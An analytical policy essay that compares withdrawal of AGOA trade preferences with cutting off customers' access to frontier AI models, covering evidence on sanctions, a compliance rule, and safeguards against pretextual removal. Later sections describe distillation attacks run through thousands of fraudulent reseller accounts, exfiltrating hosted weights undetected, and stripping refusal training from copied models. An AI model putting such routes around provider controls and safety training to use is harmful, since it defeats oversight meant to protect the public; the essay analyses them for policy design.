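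Edjigu and colleagues address this by comparing exports before and after removal, eligible goods with other goods, and countries that lost AGOA access with countries that kept it. Suppose a country is removed after a coup, and its AGOA-eligible exports fall from 100 to 48 while its other exports fall from 100 to 80. The coup may have hurt both groups, but eligible goods did 40 per cent worse than the rest (48/80 = 0.6). Weak American demand for eligible goods that year might explain part of this gap. If eligible goods also did 20 per cent worse than the rest in countries that stayed in AGOA, the estimated effect of removal is a 25 per cent fall in eligible exports (0.6/0.8 = 0.75).

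The table gives the main results. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the World Bank version.

| Group | Estimated change in exports | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible products | −39% | −66% to +7% |
| Products with heavy AGOA use before removal (over 30%) | −65% | −86% to −10% |
| Products with no AGOA use before removal | −3% | −38% to +50% |
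| Textiles and clothing | −88% | −99% to −19% |
| Removals of more than two years | −45% | −73% to +11% |
| Removals of less than two years | −13% | −46% to +39% |

The average figure, which people usually quote, is less certain than it looks because its range includes zero. The results for heavy users and for clothing are more certain. Removal made almost no difference to products that had never used the preference, as one would expect if losing the preference caused the other falls.

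The small effect of short removals is harder to interpret, because the five countries in that group (Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Mauritania and Niger) had little to lose however long they were out. AGOA covered 5 per cent of Mali's exports to the United States and less than 1 per cent of the others'. The result therefore doesn't show whether buyers wait a year or two before they leave. Better evidence on short interruptions comes from the ten-month lapse of the GSP that began in 2011, which reduced exports by about 3 per cent, according to earlier work by Hakobyan, one of the study's co-authors.

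The method accounts for a coup that hurts all of a country's exports equally, but not for one that hurts clothing factories more than vanilla farms.

### Madagascar and Ethiopia

Madagascar's case offers a way around that problem. After the army helped install a new president in 2009, the United States ended the country's AGOA eligibility from January 2010, but the European Union kept its market open to Malagasy clothes. *Political Crisis and Suspension of Duty-free Access in Madagascar* (Fukunishi, 2013) compares the country's clothing exports to the two markets. Riots in the capital should have hurt both, whereas the lost preference should have hurt only sales to the United States. To allow for differences between American and European demand, the paper makes the same comparison for Bangladesh, Cambodia, India, Pakistan and Vietnam.

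Losing AGOA reduced the value of clothing exports to the United States by 64 or 78 per cent, depending on how the calculation treats products with no shipments. The political crisis alone had cut clothing exports by 31 to 45 per cent. Each percentage point of tariff was associated with a fall of nearly 9 per cent in export value.

In 2009 Fukunishi also began surveying 98 exporting factories, collecting their figures for 2008 and following them until 2011. Of the factories that had sold only to the United States, 68 per cent closed, compared with 14 per cent of those that had sold to both the United States and other markets. The rate was about the same for factories that had never sold to the United States. More productive factories were not clearly more likely to survive.

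Estimates of the jobs lost because of Madagascar's suspension from AGOA differ widely. Beckelman and Kugler (2026), in *The Strategic Stakes of AGOA Reform and Renewal*, put the loss at 50,000 to 100,000 clothing jobs. Fukunishi attributes at most 6,405 of the low-skilled jobs lost in the surveyed factories, or 28 per cent, to the suspension. The survey covered about 65 per cent of the firms in the export zones, so the suspension might have eliminated around 10,000 jobs across the industry. The higher estimate probably includes jobs lost because of the coup and the world financial crisis.

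The economy as a whole adjusted to some extent. Brookings' *AGOA and Dutch Disease* reports that Madagascar's non-clothing exports to the United States grew from $48 million in 2010 to an estimated $194 million in 2014, and suggests that workers and capital moved from clothing into other trades. But part of that growth came from new nickel exports, and a nickel mine is unlikely to have hired many former garment workers. Clothing exports to the United States did not return to their old level until 2022, eight years after Madagascar regained eligibility.

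The evidence from Ethiopia, which lost eligibility in January 2022 over the war in Tigray, is more recent but rougher. In a survey of 169 firms, 63 per cent of those that had used AGOA said their exports to the United States had fallen, compared with 13 per cent of those that had not. Abrham and Tsehay (2024) report these figures in *The Impact of AGOA Suspension on Leather, Textile & Apparel Export* and also estimate that textile exports fell by 94 per cent. That estimate rests on 176 observations from four countries, and the same model implies that textile exports from the comparison countries rose more than fortyfold relative to other products, so the exact number deserves little weight. The survey is more believable, although it too cannot fully separate the effect of losing the preference from that of the war.

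### Who bears the loss

The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation that works with governments in poor countries, tracked 1,410 women laid off by factories in Ethiopia's Hawassa Industrial Park and compared them over 13 months with 403 workers at an unaffected factory nearby. According to IGC's *Lessons from Ethiopia's AGOA suspension amidst US tariff uncertainty*, the women's income from work halved and extreme poverty among them nearly doubled. Their spending fell by 9 per cent on average, and by 20 per cent among those out of work for more than a year.

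Some of the women received payments on top of their legal severance, either as a lump sum or in monthly instalments of the same total value. Those paid monthly coped better and were less likely to give up looking for work or leave the city. Many had said beforehand that they preferred the lump sum.

None of these women had any say in how the government fought its war. That is a fairness objection to withdrawal, but it also bears on whether withdrawal works. A sanction that falls on seamstresses sways ministers only if the seamstresses can pressure them, and a government that is fighting a civil war or has just taken power by force may not listen.

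### Whether governments changed course

Some statistical evidence suggests that governments respond to conditions when something valuable depends on them. In data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002, governments in trade agreements that tied benefits to human rights tended to become less repressive afterwards. A government at the second-worst level on a five-point scale of repression was 6 per cent more likely to improve the following year if it belonged to at least one such agreement. Agreements that only mentioned human rights made no detectable difference, and neither did human rights treaties.

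These improvements are modest, usually one step on the scale. Poor countries that were already becoming democratic were the most likely to join such agreements, and might have improved anyway. The result holds after a statistical correction for this, but such corrections are seldom conclusive. It is also weak evidence about AGOA, which existed for only about the last two of those years. Nearly all the states concerned had trade agreements with the European Union, which has its own ways of applying pressure.

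The Quincy Institute's April 2026 policy brief, *US—Africa Trade and the National Interest*, argues that AGOA's human rights and governance conditions have done little except limit trade. It points out that 15 of 47 countries were out of the programme, that most of them had not made the progress needed to return, and that several that did return, such as Mali and Niger, lost their eligibility again. Beckelman and Kugler, who would keep the conditions, also conclude that suspension did little to change the conduct of the governments of Madagascar and Ethiopia. They add that it gave the Ethiopian government a propaganda victory.

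The Quincy Institute's brief contains no statistical test, and its count is seriously biased because it covers the countries that Washington removed, where warnings had already failed. Suppose 20 governments receive a warning, 15 comply, and Washington removes the other five, one of which later reforms. The success rate among the removed countries is one in five, even though 16 of the 20 governments changed course. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of the warnings, many of which officials give in private, so the true rate for AGOA is unknown. The brief acknowledges that Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda backed down over used clothing because they feared losing AGOA.

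Counting the countries that regained eligibility would instead overstate the effect of losing it. Madagascar held an election in late 2013 and returned to AGOA the next year. But many governments and the African Union had also refused to recognise its pre-election leaders, so it is hard to say how much the loss of duty-free access for its clothing exports contributed to the election.

A third kind of evidence comes from exporters. In *Developing Countries' Utilization of GSP*, Tobin and Busch reasoned that if countries with poor labour rights risked losing the GSP, their exporters would be warier of relying on it. Using the preference costs money, because a firm has to keep records and may have to change suppliers to meet the rules of origin. A firm in a country at risk of losing the GSP should therefore want a larger tariff saving before using it. Tobin and Busch tested this on about 207,000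 combinations of country, product and year from 1997 to 2011. Exporters used the GSP more when it saved them more duty, but labour rights made no difference, either alone or in combination with the size of the saving. The labour rights result held in about nine out of ten of the 134 versions of the model they tried.

Tobin and Busch conclude that there is serious doubt whether the GSP improves labour standards. Their result supports a narrower conclusion, because they measured what exporters did, not whether any government changed its labour law. Exporters may have thought suspension unlikely since, as Tobin and Busch suggest, American importers might lobby to protect their suppliers. If exporters thought suspension unlikely, governments may well have too, and governments are unlikely to change much in response to a threat they don't expect the grantor to carry out.

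The evidence is fairly consistent if some reforms are harder on governments than others. Reversing a tariff on second-hand clothes annoys some local manufacturers, while a leader who gives up power after a coup can lose his freedom. Eswatini is probably the best evidence that losing access can change conduct. It lost eligibility over workers' rights in 2015, when 72 per cent of its exports to the United States used AGOA. Those exports had fallen by 79 per cent by the second year, and the country was back in the programme in 2018. It had a great deal to lose, and it could reform labour law without the king giving up power.

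### A rule for when complying pays

This reasoning can be written as an inequality. Complying pays when

C < q × T × (V − A)

Suppose the chance that the grantor punishes a breach (*q*) is 0.5, the recipient would then be excluded for three years (*T* = 3), and access is worth 100 a year (*V* = 100). A recipient with no alternative (*A* = 0) should accept any condition that costs less than 150 to meet (*C* < 150). If its best alternative is worth 80 a year (*A* = 80), it should accept only conditions that cost less than 30 (*C* < 30).

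The burden of complying includes whatever the recipient gives up to do so. The cloud operator would have to pay some salaries to keep proper logs. Its managers could lose their jobs for refusing a minister who wants a copy of the weights, and refusing a foreign buyer would mean turning down a large sum of money. The threat of losing access could easily be enough to make the operator keep logs but not enough to make it protect the weights.

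The rule depends on two assumptions that often fail. One is that whoever decides also bears the loss. If a country's leaders feel only a tenth of the loss because the rest falls on factory workers, the 150 in the example shrinks to 15. A state-backed operator whose government covers its losses is in a similar position, even if its hospitals suffer badly.

The other assumption is that a recipient that complies keeps its access. If it still has a 20 per cent chance of losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct, complying lowers the risk only from 50 to 20 per cent, and the most it should pay to comply falls from 150 to 90. In June 2026 the order cut off all foreign users of Fable 5 whether or not they had complied, and an order of that kind gives users no reason to behave better.

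### New tariffs and a rival market

Recent American tariffs have probably lowered *V* for AGOA countries. Members still avoid the ordinary duty, but on fewer goods if the new tariffs lead Americans to buy less from them. Beckelman and Kugler note that the general tariffs of August 2025 ended because the Supreme Court ruled them illegal. The tariffs on cars and steel were still in place in May 2026.

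Meanwhile China has raised *A*. Since 1 May 2026 it has given the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations nearly universal duty-free access to its market. *The U.S. Bought Time on AGOA. Now it Needs a Strategy* (2026), a guest column in allAfrica, points out that the offer has no expiry date. China also imported $103 billion of goods from sub-Saharan Africa in 2023, compared with $30 billion for the United States, according to the Quincy Institute.

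Small changes matter more when the alternative is nearly as good. In the example with *V* at 100 and *A* at 80, a fall in *V* to 90 halves the gap, so the maximum value of complying drops from 30 to 15. If *A* also rises to 90, the threat is worth nothing.

China's offer helps some exporters more than others, though. A copper mine would lose little without AGOA, because it can sell to whichever country pays more and most minerals face little or no ordinary American duty. A factory that sews jeans to American shops' designs cannot easily sell them in China, which makes plenty of its own. Ethiopia's textile firms kept sending most of their exports to the United States after 2022, despite having to pay the duty. The American threat is therefore strongest against countries that sell clothes, such as Lesotho and Madagascar, and weak against those that sell oil or metals.

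Access to the European market had much the same effect in Madagascar, where it kept many factories open. Fukunishi thinks the damage would have been enormous if the European Union had also withdrawn its trade preference. When grantors act together, they lower *A* for the recipient, which strengthens the threat and worsens the harm to workers.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

A customer that loses a frontier model can switch to whatever other models are still available to it. In June 2026 those included Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. If all American developers refused to serve a customer, it could still download an open-weight model. The best of these are some months behind the frontier.

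How much those months matter depends on the task. An open-weight model may summarise a patient's record almost as well as the newest frontier model, so *A* for the hospitals might be 95 out of 100. With *q* at 0.5 and *T* at 3, the operator should then accept conditions costing up to 7.5. An open-weight model is less useful to a company that defends banks against hackers, because criminals may already have the newest tools. If *A* is 40 for that company, it should accept costs of up to 90 with the same *q* and *T*. The threat of losing access is strongest against customers who need the newest and most dangerous capabilities, which helps a provider because it has most reason to worry about those customers.

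An excluded customer can still use open-weight models. These trail the frontier by some months but improve as it advances, so the customer doesn't necessarily fall further behind. *A* would fall and the threat would become stronger if developers stopped publishing weights or the gap widened. If the gap closed, the provider could withhold little except service and technical support.

Switching models also has a cost of its own. The hospitals would have to test a replacement on their records and retrain staff, even if it turned out to work just as well. With a one-off switching cost *F*, the rule becomes

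C < q × [T × (V − A) + F]

If *F* is 40, the most the operator should pay rises from 7.5 to 27.5. But this part of the threat may work only once, because an operator that has been through one cut-off will probably keep a second model tested and ready, so its next switch will cost little. A sensible hospital administrator who read about the events of June 2026 would also ask for a backup model.

The length of exclusion also matters. Foreign users were without Fable 5 for less than three weeks, which makes *T* about 0.05 years. With *V* at 100 and *A* at 80, and leaving switching costs aside, a recipient would have reason to give up only 1 to avoid even certain punishment of that length. Conduct depends on the length recipients expect, and nobody knew in June that the interruption would be so short. But if recipients come to expect three weeks, many will wait it out rather than change their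 conduct.

A single company's threat is weaker than a government's for the same reason that the United States' threat was weaker without the European Union. If Anthropic alone dropped the operator, a competitor might sign it up the following week. A government can stop all its developers from selling to the same customer, which leaves the customer with open-weight and foreign models. Developers could agree to refuse a customer that had leaked weights, but competition law may restrict such agreements. If the operator has kept a working copy of the model, it can use that copy as its best alternative.

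### Whether the threat discourages investment

Critics of AGOA's yearly review argue that the fear of losing access stops firms from building the factories that would make access valuable. Beckelman and Kugler say that the yearly and out-of-cycle reviews discourage long-term foreign investment. The Quincy Institute makes the same complaint and would drop the human rights and governance conditions. If they are right, the reviews weaken their own threat, because a country with no export factories loses nothing when its access ends.

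Suppose a factory costs 300 to build and earns 100 a year for five years, but nothing once the country loses access. If the country has a 10 per cent chance each year, including the first, of losing access permanently, the factory's expected earnings are about 369 and it is worth building. At 20 per cent, expected earnings fall to about 269, which is less than the building cost. Investors may therefore accept a moderate risk but stay away when it is somewhat higher.

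The evidence on how much the risk of losing access deters firms is mixed. Tobin and Busch found no sign that exporters in countries with poor labour rights avoided the GSP. But they studied whether firms claimed a preference on goods they were already exporting, which is a much smaller commitment than building a factory. Ethiopia is more informative. Its government spent more than $1.5 billion on industrial parks. Abrham and Tsehay report that the parks had attracted 66 foreign firms, which invested about $740 million, although the country faced a review every year. So the possibility of removal did not keep investors out, at least while they thought it remote. But 18 foreign companies in Hawassa stopped operating within months of Ethiopia's removal.

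Investors in other countries may have learnt from this, though nobody appears to have measured whether they have. They also have to worry that Congress will let the programme expire, and dropping the conditions, as the Quincy Institute proposes, would not reduce that risk.

A better remedy is to make the risk of losing access depend on a government's conduct. If a country that keeps the conditions is almost certain to stay in the programme, investors can build there with some confidence, and the threat of removal discourages investment mainly where governments are likely to misbehave. Investors still have to predict what the government will do, but they don't also have to predict how Washington will respond.

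Fear of losing a model is probably less damaging, because much of what the cloud operator builds around it would work with another one. The operator could run an open-weight model on its servers and use the hospitals' test records to check any replacement. It would be reluctant to pay for work tied to a single provider, such as training staff on one company's tools. Some of that reluctance is healthy in a hospital. But the more carefully the hospitals prepare for a cut-off, the less the operator has to fear from one.

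## Whether the stated conditions decide who keeps access

The threat of removal gives a government a reason to behave well only if behaving well protects its access, which is doubtful under AGOA. *The politics of human rights trade sanctions* (2024), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, finds that American trade, investment and security interests strongly influenced presidents' decisions to end countries' AGOA status, while a country's human rights record, including killings by the state, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

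A statistical link between American interests and terminations does not show that presidents ignored the law, because American trade, investment and security are among AGOA's conditions. A president who removes a country for keeping out American chickens is doing what Congress asked, but one who spares a government because American companies have invested heavily there is not. Either kind of decision could produce the link.

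Killings are also only one kind of bad conduct. Presidents have removed 19 countries, at least six of them after a coup or another unconstitutional change of government. A bloodless coup breaks the conditions on political pluralism and the rule of law, but it may hardly change the number of people the state kills. Terminations could therefore be closely related to coups even if they are only weakly related to killings.

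Critics often compare the countries that lost access with those that kept it. Afronomicslaw's *US Suspends Four Countries from AGOA* (2023) checked the four removals announced that October against the 2022 Human Freedom Index, and found that only one of the four countries, the Central African Republic, was among the ten lowest-ranked AGOA members. This is an unfair test of the decisions on Gabon and Niger, because both countries had coups in 2023 that the 2022 index could not reflect. It is harder to explain why the other nine countries in the bottom ten kept access.

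### Labour rights and protection at home

The evidence on the GSP, whose criteria AGOA countries must also meet, is more favourable to the grantor. In *Protecting Workers Abroad and Industries at Home*, Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci (2018) examined whether American officials enforced the GSP's labour conditions sincerely or used them to shield American producers from competition. They scored labour rights in 150 countries from 1986 to 2012 on a scale from 0 (well protected) to 2 (severe violations). They estimated how this score affected a country's chance of being reviewed or suspended, controlling for its income, population, exports and voting record at the United Nations.

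Compared with a country whose labour record was one standard deviation better than average, a country whose record was one standard deviation worse than average was about twice as likely to be under review and more than four times as likely to be out of the programme. Exports that competed with vulnerable American industries made a review more likely but had no detectable effect on suspension.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues also looked directly for disguised protectionism. Suppose two countries jail union organisers, and one sells steel to the United States while the other sells coffee. If officials were using labour rights as a pretext, the steel exporter should be punished more for the same abuse. The researchers found no such pattern.

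Foreign policy did affect which countries lost their benefits. Among countries with the same labour record, those that voted less like the United States at the United Nations were more likely to lose them. Pakistan lost the preference on many of its main exports after its nuclear tests in the 1990s, and got it back when it became an ally against terrorism.

One weakness of the study is that its labour scores come from State Department reports, so the government that made the decisions also supplied the evidence for judging them. The results were similar, though, with another labour index and with measures of political terror and democracy.

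The labour conditions also governed very little trade. Under the GSP, officials can withdraw the preference from a single product of a single country once that country's sales of it to the United States pass a limit, which in 2016 was $175 million or half of all American imports of the product. Between 2002 and 2009 these limits excluded an average of $6.5 billion of goods a year from the preference, 30 times the $216 million that lost it over workers' rights. Officials could have considered labour rights in these decisions too, but labour rights explained none of the value they excluded, while competition with American industry explained much of it.

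Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute the difference to who files the petitions. The American union federation AFL-CIO and the International Labor Rights Forum were involved in more than three-quarters of the labour petitions against whole countries. Only parties with a material stake, mostly companies, may petition about a single product. No company had ever filed a petition about a country's labour rights.

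### The removal of Rwanda and South Africa

President Trump's decision to remove Rwanda and South Africa from AGOA starting in January 2027 rests on broad grounds. The United States Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement* (2026) lists six concerns about Rwanda: trade and investment barriers, the rule of law, political pluralism, workers' rights, human rights, and threats to American security and foreign policy. allAfrica's *What Now?* (2026) reports that Greer cited trade and investment barriers, corruption, and threats to security and foreign policy in South Africa's case. According to Boechat, Trump's letter to President Cyril Ramaphosa objected to South Africa's cooperation with governments that concern Washington.

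Washington had been more specific before the decision. In September Ramaphosa was weighing his answer to a set of demands from Trump, with trade preferences among the things at stake, wrote Fabricius (2026), in *Ramaphosa to provide ‘timely’ reply to Trump’s five asks*. Gumede and Imray describe three changes that the United States had pressed for:

- treating crime against farmers as a priority,
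- exempting American businesses from affirmative action requirements,
- repealing a law that allows the state to take some private land without compensation.

These demands only partly match the official grounds. The affirmative action rules and the land law are arguably barriers to American investment. But the demand about farm crime does not clearly match any of the three grounds, and none of the demands concerns corruption.

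Critics see South Africa's removal as part of a wider campaign. allAfrica's *U.S. Suspends South Africa, Rwanda From Agoa* (2026), a Nigerian newspaper's report, calls it the latest measure to follow Trump's false accusation that the country's government persecutes white South Africans. The administration also objects to South Africa's ties with Iran and criticism of Israel. A few days before the decision, it shut the country out of a meeting of G20 foreign ministers.

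The administration replies that South Africa knew what was expected and refused. The US ambassador in Pretoria, Brent Bozell, called the removal "a predictable and preventable outcome". South Africa's government had "constructively responded" to American concerns, according to the article on allAfrica, but its foreign minister had said that it would not "surrender its sovereignty".

Bozell has a point, since the law does make trade barriers and foreign policy grounds for removal. But it doesn't define the foreign policy condition, so almost any serious dispute with Washington can qualify. The decision can be lawful and still have little to do with how South Africa treats its own citizens. The Quincy Institute's proposal to drop the human rights and governance conditions would not have helped, because two of the three official grounds would remain.

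Rwanda's case is more serious and equally hard to interpret. In 2018 the White House based the partial suspension only on Rwanda's barriers to American clothing. In the week before the 2026 decision, the United States imposed sanctions on Rwanda's defence ministry over its alleged support for M23, a rebel group that has seized large areas of eastern Congo. Rwanda denies the support. Before those sanctions, its foreign minister, Olivier Nduhungirehe, said his country must not be a "scapegoat" for Congo's problems, according to eNCA's *Trump terminates South Africa from AGOA* (2026). Backing an armed group in a neighbouring country is grave misconduct that the security condition plausibly covers. But the list has six concerns, so Rwanda's government cannot tell whether breaking with M23 would be enough, or whether it must also tolerate more opposition and cut its tariffs on used clothes.

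South Africa's trade minister, Parks Tau, has said that his government will keep negotiating, as allAfrica's *Trump Trade Axe Hangs Over South African Exporters* (2026) reports. The government has also promised to support the affected industries. Before the decision, the trade ministry played down the stakes, saying that AGOA goods made up only about 10 per cent of the country's exports to the United States and 1 per cent of those worldwide, according to allAfrica's *U.S. to Drop South Africa, Rwanda from AGOA Duty-Free Trade Initiative* (2026). Citrus growers and trade unions were much more worried. A columnist in Rwanda's New Times, republished by allAfrica, urged his government to keep talking to Washington while looking for other markets. Trump has so far announced only an intention, so he could still change his mind.

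### The case for discretion and its cost

It would be a mistake to make penalties automatic. In 2011, 35 of the 106 GSP countries with a labour score had severe violations, and another 66 had moderate ones. A rule that expelled every severe violator would have removed a third of these countries, and one that also expelled moderate violators would have left five. Many of the workers the rule was meant to protect would have lost their jobs.

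A grantor with discretion can choose a less damaging penalty, such as Rwanda's partial suspension in 2018. Afronomicslaw suggests penalising the individuals responsible and studying how a removal would affect vulnerable people before imposing it, but an automatic rule allows neither.

Automatic rules also tend to shift discretion elsewhere, such as to deciding whether the rule applies. American law bars most aid to a government that came to power through a military coup. When Egypt's army overthrew the elected president in 2013, the Obama administration avoided triggering the ban by declining to decide whether it was a coup.

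Still, discretion weakens governments' reason to comply, because good conduct may barely lower their risk of suspension. Less than 1 per cent of GSP countries were under full suspension at any time, so the fourfold difference that Hafner-Burton and colleagues found is small in absolute terms. If a bad labour record carried a 1 per cent chance of suspension and a good one a 0.25 per cent chance, reform would reduce the risk by only 0.75 percentage points, which would persuade few governments to legalise independent unions. The threat of a review was more common, at about 5 per cent, and may have had more influence.

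Leniency has a similar effect. *Tools of Trade*, by the corporate accountability campaign group ICAR, argues that giving duty-free access to countries with some of the world's worst labour records undermines the GSP's credibility. A government that sees a worse offender keep its benefits will reasonably conclude that something other than labour rights decides who keeps them.

### Safety terms as a pretext

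A grantor could misuse the cloud operator's safety terms in the same way. Suppose the operator's government votes against the United States at the United Nations, and Washington wants to punish it. An auditor finds that two weeks of access logs are missing, and officials cite the missing logs when they press the provider to withdraw the model, even though three other operators with the same fault keep theirs.

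Such a pretext will often be available. If an operator has a 10 per cent chance each year of a minor failure under each of six safety terms, and the failures are independent, it has a 47 per cent chance of at least one failure a year. Stricter terms make pretexts more common, because more operators will be breaching at least one term at any given time.

The motive could also be commercial. A provider that sells its own cloud services might want the hospitals as direct customers and use a security finding as a pretext to get them. It could also follow the stated conditions scrupulously when deciding on terminations but let commercial interest decide everything else, much as American officials did under the GSP. Getting a new model in June instead of December may matter more to most customers than terminations, which are rare. Safeguards should therefore cover usage limits and the order in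 which customers get new models, as well as termination.

Favouritism would do more harm in AI than it does in trade. When Washington overlooks poor labour law in a friendly country, the harm falls mostly on that country's workers. If Washington overlooks weak security at a friendly operator, thieves may steal a model and use it against anyone.

### What each safeguard would change

Discretion can go wrong in at least three ways, and no single safeguard prevents them all.

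| Safeguard | False finding | Minor breach as a pretext | Serious breach overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Easier to dispute | Visible if the grantor also publishes its reasons for keeping others | Visible on the same condition |
| Independent technical findings | Much less likely | Little change, since the grantor still picks the penalty | Visible, but the grantor can ignore it |
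| Appeal | Reversible, after some delay | Reversible if the tribunal can compare cases | No change unless outsiders can appeal |
| Several grantors deciding together | Less likely, unless they share the motive | Less likely, unless they share the motive | Less likely if a majority can remove |
| Bar on grounds unrelated to safety | No change | Gives a tribunal a rule to apply | Helps only if it also covers reasons for leniency |

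Published reasons are most useful when they cover every recipient. If USTR explained each year why it had kept each AGOA member, South Africa could point to members with similar barriers to American farm goods. A provider could likewise publish its response to each operator's failures. Ten or twenty operators would be too few to repeat the statistical test for disguised protectionism, but a journalist could compare two similar cases.

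An independent technical body suits AI better than it suits AGOA, because an inspector can check whether a server accepts connections from outside but cannot measure a threat to American foreign policy. The body should report the facts and let someone else decide the penalty. It also needs income that does not depend on the provider or the operator, such as a fee that all operators pay into a common fund.

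*Rethinking the AGOA Model* (2017) points out that the president may withdraw a country's status "without right of appeal". An appeal would do little to protect an AI operator if the tribunal could consider only whether the logs were missing. It would also have to consider whether other operators had lost access to a model over missing logs. Operators will never appeal decisions in their favour, so hospitals and security researchers should be able to challenge a decision not to act on a serious breach.

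Removal decisions can be both fairer and more reliable when several governments make them jointly. Suppose three governments share the decision, each has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to remove the operator for an unrelated reason, and two votes are enough. If their motives are independent, the chance of an improper removal falls from 20 to about 10 per cent. If each would also recognise a genuine breach 90 per cent of the time, at least two would do so about 97 per cent of the time. Requiring all three to agree would nearly eliminate improper removals, but it would miss 27 per cent of genuine breaches. These figures are optimistic, because allied governments often have the same quarrels and the same companies to please. Collecting votes also takes time, so one party would still need the power to suspend access in an emergency.

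A bar on unrelated grounds is the only one of the five that addresses an openly political withdrawal. A provider could fairly easily write it into its contract, but a government is unlikely to give up the power to cut off a foreign company for national security reasons. The government might accept a weaker rule that lets it end the operator's access over a diplomatic dispute, provided it states that reason, uses its ordinary sanctions powers and records no safety breach. The hospitals would lose the model either way, but they would know the operator had looked after it properly, and other operators would still have a reason to do the same.

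## What withdrawal cannot take back from a system that can be copied

Fair rules for withdrawing access do little good if the recipient can keep what it had. AGOA hardly has this problem. A clothing factory in Lesotho claims the duty-free rate each time a container of its shirts reaches an American port. If the president ends Lesotho's eligibility on 1 January, the ordinary duty applies to every container that arrives from then on. The factory may rush out extra orders during the 60 days' notice, and it keeps its sewing machines, its trained staff and the money from past sales, but none of these restores the lower rate.

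A provider hands over a model's weights only once, and the files keep working without further permission. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the defining feature of downloadable weights is that people can run and adapt the model themselves without continuing to depend on its supplier. How much withdrawal takes away therefore depends on the form of access.

| Benefit | What a cut-off removes | What the recipient keeps |
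|---|---|---|
| Duty-free entry under AGOA | The lower rate on all later shipments | Past earnings, factories, skills |
| API access | The service and all later models | Past outputs, software built with the model, any distilled model |
| Hosted weights, no copy outside | The model, once the provider has wiped or collected the machines | The same as with API access |
| Hosted weights, a copy outside | Updates, support, legal permission | A working model |
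| Released weights | Updates, support, sometimes legal permission | A working model, as does everyone else who downloaded it |

### What an API customer keeps

When a provider closes the cloud operator's API account, the next request from a hospital fails. Summaries already in patients' files remain, as does any software that the operator's programmers wrote with the model's help, such as a program that books scan appointments.

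The operator may also have used the model's answers to train a distilled model of its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the stronger model's answers usually come through an API.

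An ordinary customer collects such answers by using the service. At 100,000 requests a day, the operator would have 16 million answers after 160 days. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) obtained about the same number of exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories chose their questions to draw out valuable skills such as programming. The operator's questions are about blood tests and ministry correspondence, so its archive would teach a model little else, but the hospitals need only record summaries. A safety term that requires the operator to log requests could help it build the archive. The provider could reduce that risk by requiring the operator to delete logged answers after a few weeks, except those that belong in a patient's file.

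Distillation copies some skills much better than others. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. On harder competition problems it reached only 12 to 16 per cent, and training on questions and answers alone had already brought it to 11 per cent. A larger model would probably learn more. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) reports that a model can learn to carry out long tasks from a closed model's visible answers and short summaries of its reasoning, so hiding the full reasoning only partly protects a provider.

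### How much distillation matters

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), says that the practice is the core of those companies' development strategy and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said the practice is common everywhere, including in the United States, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

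Chinese developers almost certainly train their models on the output of American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and finds increasingly sophisticated uses of that output. The practice appeals to companies short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

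It is much less clear how much these companies depend on distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start but is far from the main source of Chinese progress, which would not slow much without it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

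The dates partly support the sceptics. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total because of the American order in June. Unless Moonshot had the data earlier, Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. But if the agencies are right, those few weeks were long enough to collect something useful, and closing the accounts afterwards would not have recovered it.

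A ban also does not reliably keep a determined distiller out. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the three laboratories had no legitimate access to lose. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and a new account replaced each one that Anthropic closed. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that even with perfect control of accounts, a laboratory could buy the answers that other customers already hold. The operator could be one of the customers selling them.

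### Hosted weights and proof of deletion

Ending a hosting arrangement cuts off access if no copy of the model has left the protected machines. The provider may never find out whether one has, because sending even a very large model abroad takes only a few hours.

The operator can certify that it has deleted everything, but auditors can inspect only the servers they know about. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator kept a copy, and an audit would find such a copy 60 per cent of the time. A clean audit should lower the provider's estimate to about 4 per cent. That reduction is useful, but a customs officer enforcing AGOA needs no such estimate, because she can inspect the goods and check the public list of eligible countries.

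A copy outside the provider's control is also likely to be less safe than the service it came from. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring users, banning them and filtering their requests all require control over access. It adds that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily and, according to Gomes, at very little cost. Anthropic thinks distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the operator has a hidden copy, a cut-off ends whatever supervision the provider still had and leaves the model's abilities intact.

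### What ending a licence can do

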